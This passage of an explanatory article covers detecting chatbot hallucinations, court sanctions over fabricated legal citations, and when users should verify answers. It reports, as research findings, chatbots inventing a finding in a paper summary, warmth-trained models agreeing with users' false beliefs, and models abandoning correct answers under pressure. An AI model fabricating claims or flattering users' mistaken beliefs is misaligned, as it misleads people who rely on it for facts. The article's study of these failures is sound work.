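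*Too Consistent to Detect* found that semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 at detecting errors that changed from one sample to the next, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 at detecting errors that were repeated across samples. Larger models made far fewer changing errors than smaller ones, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Repeated errors therefore make up a greater share of larger models' errors, which may partly explain why semantic entropy did so badly with GPT-5.4.

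This test depends on randomness, which users are often told to switch off. At temperature zero, the ten answers would nearly always agree, so the entropy would be zero whether the answer was right or wrong. A developer can still show users the temperature-zero answer and use a higher temperature only for the extra samples in the check.

Raising the temperature makes a model's answers vary more across repeated samples, whether its most likely answer is right or wrong. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 99 percent and a single alternative 1 percent. The chance that ten samples include the alternative is about 10 percent at a temperature of 1 and about 37 percent at 1.5. A higher temperature can therefore help expose an error, but it also makes correct answers look less certain.

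Pawar and colleagues tried five temperatures from 0.3 to 1.2 and found that raising the temperature didn't consistently improve detection. On questions that required several facts, their combined detector's score rose from 0.634 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.706 at 1.2. On ambiguous questions, it fell from 0.700 to 0.461. Taking more samples didn't reliably help either. Of the sample counts they tried, from 3 to 20, ten gave the best average score.

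### Checking each claim with another system

An outside check can catch an error the model repeats because it doesn't rely on the model's own confidence. The simplest version uses ordinary software to look up whether a web address, court case or software package exists. This takes little computation and works well for detecting fabrications, but it doesn't show whether a real source supports a claim.

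For that, developers usually use a second language model with web access. The checker that Fan and colleagues built works in stages:

1. A model extracts individual claims from the answer, with the source cited for each.
2. It searches the web up to five times for evidence and stops early if it finds enough.
3. Software downloads the most promising pages and PDFs and selects the relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
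4. A model decides whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim.

The researchers compared the checker's verdicts with those of two postgraduate students, who took about ten hours to assess more than 120 claims about research papers. The checker agreed with the students 97 percent of the time on whether the reference was correct, and 87.9 percent of the time on whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5 percent of the claims for that second question. An older checker that used only the short extracts shown in search results reached 81.8 percent.

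As with warnings about false premises, the value of such a checker depends on how common errors are. Suppose it correctly judges 88 percent of both supported and unsupported claims, and checks 1,000 claims of which 300 are unsupported. It catches 264 of them and wrongly flags 84 good claims, so about three-quarters of its warnings are right. If only 8 of the 1,000 claims are wrong, as in OpenAI's test of typical ChatGPT conversations, it catches 7 of them and wrongly flags 119 good claims, so only about 6 percent of its warnings are right.

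The second model should preferably come from a different family, because different models tend to make different errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer to some questions every time. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6 percent of those questions. Other pairs of models may share more errors, especially misconceptions common on the web.

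The researchers used this difference to build a better detector. They trained a small program to recognize wrong answers from a model's internal activity, then added the activity of a second model as it processed the same answer. For repeated errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, the detector's score rose from 0.825 to 0.879 with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B as the second model. Even a Llama with 3 billion weights raised it to 0.845. The detector needs access to the models' internal activity, which companies such as OpenAI don't offer for their main models.

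Using the same model as writer and judge is riskier. In *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues at the heating and cooling company Trane Technologies had GPT-5 rewrite a project plan until it judged two versions in a row to be similar enough. GPT-5 then rated the final plan better than the first in 75 of 100 trials. The researchers warn that this risks circular approval, because the model is judging its own work.

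A second model can also adopt errors from the text it is checking, as o1-mini seemed to do when it read other models' conversations with biased patients. A checker that consults original sources should be less likely to do this.

### Which errors can each method catch?

The table gives a rough comparison, based on how the methods work and how they did in these tests.

| Error | Search with citations | Training to decline | Repeated sampling | Separate claim check |
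| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A guess that changes each time | Often prevents it | Often prevents it | Usually catches it | Often catches it |
| The same false answer every time | Often prevents it if good pages exist | Unreliable | Misses it | Often catches it |
| An invented reference | Usually prevents it | Sometimes prevents it | Catches it if the invention varies | Usually catches it |
| A real source that doesn't support the claim | Often leaves it in place | Little evidence | Catches it only if the claim varies | Catches it if the checker has the full source |
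| A faithful answer from a false source | Can cause it | Little evidence | Usually misses it | Catches it only with better sources |

Alansari and Luqman also conclude from their survey that no single method is enough, and they recommend combining methods with different weaknesses. One combination is to sample several answers to each question and run a more expensive claim check only when they disagree. This would save money, but it would miss every false answer that the model repeats consistently. For a drug dose or a legal deadline, it would be safer to check the claim even when all the answers agree.

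## When can a person rely on a chatbot for a fact?

Every safeguard lets some false answers through, which leaves the reader to catch them. Readers often fail to, even on subjects they know well.

### Why readers miss errors

In 2026, researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands showed people conversations with a chatbot about *The Lord of the Rings*. The chatbot's answers were either fluent or curt, and some conversations contained hallucinations. All the participants had passed a quiz on the subject, but most missed the errors. They rated a fluent chatbot that gave false information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

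People reading about a fantasy novel have little reason to be careful, so the experiment may exaggerate how many errors people miss when an answer matters to them. But careful readers may also be unable to spot an error. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude to summarize a paper. Claude wrote that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27 percent. Illingworth had co-written the paper, a study of poetry workshops about environmental change with two community groups in Manchester and Bristol. It did not cover memory or contain the 27 percent figure. Claude also gave the wrong year.

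Illingworth caught the error only because he had written the paper. The summary sounded as confident as an abstract, and he points out that an exact figure makes a sentence seem as if someone has checked it.

The quality of a chatbot's writing doesn't help a person judge whether a claim is true, because a model writes equally polished text whether or not it has learned the fact. People judge most other sources partly by how they are written. A letter claiming to be from a bank is probably a fraud if it is full of spelling mistakes, and someone who uses technical terms correctly has probably studied the subject. Magnus's *On trusting chatbots* surveys the strategies people use with more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new problem.

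*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports a Penn State University experiment in which people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even if its information was "ridiculously wrong". A Russian newspaper's account of what seems to be the same experiment, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), says there were 477 participants and that only about half of people used fact-checking. In a Danish study of 24 people, participants found confident answers more credible, though Aalborg University notes that some became skeptical when the chatbot seemed too sure of itself.

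Training a chatbot to be friendly can make its answers less accurate. Researchers retrained five models to sound warmer and compared them with the originals (University of Oxford, 2026). The warmer versions made 10 to 30 percent more mistakes on subjects such as medical advice and conspiracy theories, according to the Oxford Internet Institute, and were about 40 percent more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Training for warmth can therefore produce more errors and make people less likely to question them.

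Whether people check an answer seems to depend more on the person than on the answer. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that some users always check and others never do. A warning may help. In an experiment with 419 people, *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) found that a warning about hallucination lowered people's belief in hallucinated text but not in genuine text. Warnings work less well on models, which often start to reject true statements too.

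### What unchecked answers have cost

The best records of people relying on false answers come from courts, because a judge or an opposing lawyer can look up every case a document cites. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. (The American Bar Association's magazine profiled him in Robert (2026), *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.) On October 10, 2026, the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, which sells access to American legal data.

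The number of American entries involving a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 up to early October. People representing themselves account for 885 of the American entries, compared with 587 for lawyers. In June 2026, Canada had the most cases after the United States, with 173, followed by Australia with 74 and Britain with 59, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

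These figures count court decisions, not punishments or false citations. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. It doesn't include false citations that nobody noticed. The cause of the errors can also be uncertain. In one Missouri case on the list, Charlotin notes that the court later accepted an audit suggesting that a person, not AI, had made the errors.

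Many of the decisions end in a warning. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, Vaquill counted 116 with a professional sanction and 158 with a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment, counting awards of the other side's legal fees, was $3,000. The table shows some of the heavier sanctions.

| Court and date | What the lawyers did | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal court in New York, June 2023 | Made false and misleading statements to the court | $5,000 |
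| Colorado disciplinary judge, November 2023 | Found the problem before a hearing, didn't tell the court and falsely blamed an intern | Suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served |
| Federal court in Oregon, December 2025 and March 2026 | Deleted fake cases but left in the statements of law | $110,204 |
| Federal appeals court in the western United States, June 2026 | Did not disclose the use of AI when correcting the errors | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court |
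| European Court of Human Rights, November 2026 | Cited fictitious cases and paragraphs, and real cases that did not support the argument | Two-year ban from representing people there |

Several of these courts objected both to the errors and to what the lawyers did once the errors were discovered. In a sixth case, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have fined her less if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

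The lawyer in the European case called her mistakes "inaccuracies" and "citation errors". According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants* (2026), a quick look at the court's free database would have exposed many of them.

Such errors also take up the time of opposing lawyers and judges. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports judges' complaints that invented citations distract them from the merits of a case. A federal judge in New York imposed sanctions that ended a case and ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the problem, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. ChatGPT also made up police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court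 fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

*Scientists find a new way to spot AI 'hallucinations'* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that in February 2024 a tribunal made Air Canada honor a discount that its customer-support chatbot had wrongly offered to a passenger. Someone who got the same wrong answer from ChatGPT, which the airline doesn't run, would probably have a much weaker claim against the airline, so it makes sense to ask about a company's terms on its own site and keep a copy of the reply.

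### When is a check worth making?

Nobody can check everything, and most answers don't need it. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how likely an error is, what it would cost, and how cheaply the user can find it. A check pays for itself when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the probability that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* is the cost of the check, including the value of the user's time.

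The table applies this to a well-known date, a drug dose and a legal citation. The amounts are rough guesses for illustration, and *d* is 90 percent throughout.

| Request | Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Cost of check | Expected saving from the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Date of the first Moon landing, for a chat with a friend | 0.1% | $5 | $1 | less than 1 cent |
| The same date, for a bronze plaque | 0.1% | $2,000 | $1 | $1.80 |
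| A drug dose | 1% | $50,000 | $5 | $450 |
| A case cited in a court filing | 10% | $3,000 | $10 | $270 |

**A well-known date.** Thousands of accurate pages give the date of the Moon landing, so a chatbot will almost never get it wrong. In conversation, a mistake does little harm, and checking the date is a waste of time. It is worth a minute's check before someone pays to have it engraved on a plaque, even though the chance of an error is the same. A check can also reveal that the date depends on the time zone, since it was July 20, 1969, in the United States and already July 21 in Britain when Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon.

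**A drug dose.** A wrong dose can do so much harm that the exact chance of an error hardly matters. With the figures in the table, checking would stop being worthwhile only if the chatbot got fewer than one dose in 9,000 wrong, and researchers have measured far higher error rates on medical questions. Checking is also easy, since the package leaflet gives the standard dose and a pharmacist can answer questions about it.

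An answer about a dose can be correct in general but wrong for the person asking. The right amount may depend on age, weight, kidney function or other medicines, and a user who doesn't know this may not mention them. Machine Learning for Science (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which chatbots working alone got the right medical answer almost 95 percent of the time, while people using the same chatbots got it less than 35 percent of the time. So *p* can be far lower than a chatbot's score on a medical exam.

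**Legal citations** are often wrong. In the test by Fan and colleagues, models hallucinated about a third of their claims about legal cases even when they could search the web. Research tools built for lawyers do better but aren't safe to rely on either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that put the hallucination rates of such tools at 17 to 33 percent. Charlotin attributes the errors to AI being good at recognizing patterns and legal citations always having the same format.

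Small risks add up across a document. If each citation has a 2 percent chance of being invented, a filing with 20 of them has about a 33 percent chance of containing at least one fake.

After finding the case in a legal database, the lawyer still has to read the cited passage and confirm that the decision stands. The European court's list of errors included invented paragraphs in real judgments and real judgments that contradicted the lawyer's argument. Charlotin's database also has filings that relied on repealed laws and overturned decisions. If the case is fake, the lawyer has to find a new source for the statement of law it supported or remove that statement too, as the lawyers in the Oregon case learned.

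A user rarely knows *p* precisely but can estimate it fairly well from the type of question. Errors are less likely when many independent pages cover a fact and it hasn't changed for years. They are more likely with obscure people, recent events, exact figures, references and rules that vary from place to place.

### Which checks carry information?

A check is informative if its result is usually different for right and wrong answers. The table shows what four checks would reveal about an answer that has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. The first two columns of figures are invented, and the last two follow from them.

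| Check | Raises a doubt if the answer is wrong | Raises a doubt if the answer is right | Chance of error if no doubt arises | Chance of error if a doubt arises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looking for an unsure tone | 4% | 2% | 9.8% | 18% |
| Asking "are you sure?" | 60% | 50% | 8.2% | 12% |
| Asking again neutrally in a new conversation | 50% | 5% | 5.5% | 53% |
| Opening the source | 90% | 2% | 1.1% | 83% |

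A confident tone tells the reader almost nothing, because chatbots use it for nearly every answer.

Asking a chatbot "are you sure?" often changes its answer, but it changes right answers as well as wrong ones. Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers disagreed with correct answers from 15 models. Every model eventually accepted a false statement after repeated pressure, though not on every question. A single "are you sure?" is milder, but in the medical test by Manoranjan and colleagues, models dropped some of their most confident diagnoses after only a neutral follow-up question.

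It is more useful to ask a chatbot for something the user can inspect, such as the source or the steps of a calculation. If the chatbot changes its answer, the user should check whether new evidence justifies the change, because often there is none.

Repeating a question in a new conversation removes the earlier answer, and any hints the user gave, from the model's input. The wording should not suggest which answer the user expects. It helps to ask whether a thing exists before asking about its details, since most models in Jung and Gonen's test were much better at rejecting an invented term when asked directly whether it existed. Repeating the question is a manual version of the automatic checks that compare several answers, and like them it can't catch an error that the model makes every time.

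Asking a different company's chatbot avoids part of that problem. Yazan and colleagues found that people who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, while searching the web did not predict higher accuracy. People chose whether to consult a second chatbot, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. Two chatbots can also read the same false page.

Opening the source is the most informative of these checks, and Illingworth estimates that it takes about two minutes. He asks the chatbot for the title, author, year and link behind every number and factual statement, and for the exact sentence that supports it. The chatbot can invent that sentence too, so the user still has to find it on the page. A working link does not prove that the reference is real, because the Deakin University researchers found real codes attached to invented references.

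The supporting sentence matters because Illingworth now encounters exaggeration more often than invention. He no longer gets references that don't exist, but he does get summaries that present a correlation as a cause. A 2025 study by Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared almost 5,000 AI summaries with the scientific texts they came from. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports that chatbots drew inaccurate conclusions in up to 73 percent of cases. In one part of the study, AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as expert summaries of the same articles to contain broad generalizations.

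Even a source that supports the claim can be wrong or out of date, like the papers on bixonimania. When the stakes are high, the user should look for a second source that didn't get its information from the first.

### The case for relying on chatbots

To be worth using, a chatbot only has to be better than what the person would otherwise do, which is often to trust their memory, ask a friend or read the first search result. Suppose someone's memory is right 80 percent of the time on a certain kind of question and a chatbot is right 97 percent of the time. If they rely on memory because the chatbot sometimes makes things up, they will be wrong almost seven times as often.

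Chatbots can be very accurate on widely discussed subjects. In a 2024 study in which a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories, a professional fact-checker examined 128 of its claims. According to IO+, 99.2 percent were true, 0.8 percent were misleading and none were completely false.

A chatbot's accuracy depends on its instructions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The model could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and participants rated the version that argued for the conspiracy as more informative. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. Feeling informed was therefore not a reliable sign of accuracy in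 this experiment, though ordinary chatbots are not usually instructed to mislead.

The case is also strong for people who can't get expert help. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, note that 98 percent of tenants in New York eviction proceedings had no lawyer in 2013. For many such tenants, the alternative to a chatbot would be no advice at all. But Lou and Shin argue that people without lawyers are also the least able to notice wrong answers, and that their questions are the most likely to cause errors because they leave out important facts or start from mistaken ideas about the law.

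Using a good chatbot doesn't always lead to better results than going without one. In the *Nature Medicine* study, people who used chatbots did no better than those who didn't, although the chatbots alone were nearly always right. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing details. A user can help by giving all the facts, including those that seem irrelevant, and by asking what other information the chatbot needs.

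Chatbots are also useful for finding facts that are hard to look up but easy to check. A tenant who doesn't know the legal term for a problem can describe it in ordinary words, get the name of a law, and then read the law on a government website. Illingworth sometimes gets a relevant source from a chatbot that he had never read. If the suggestion is wrong, the user loses a few minutes. This doesn't work when the answer is hard to check, such as the claim that no court has ever ruled on a question, because no single page can confirm it.
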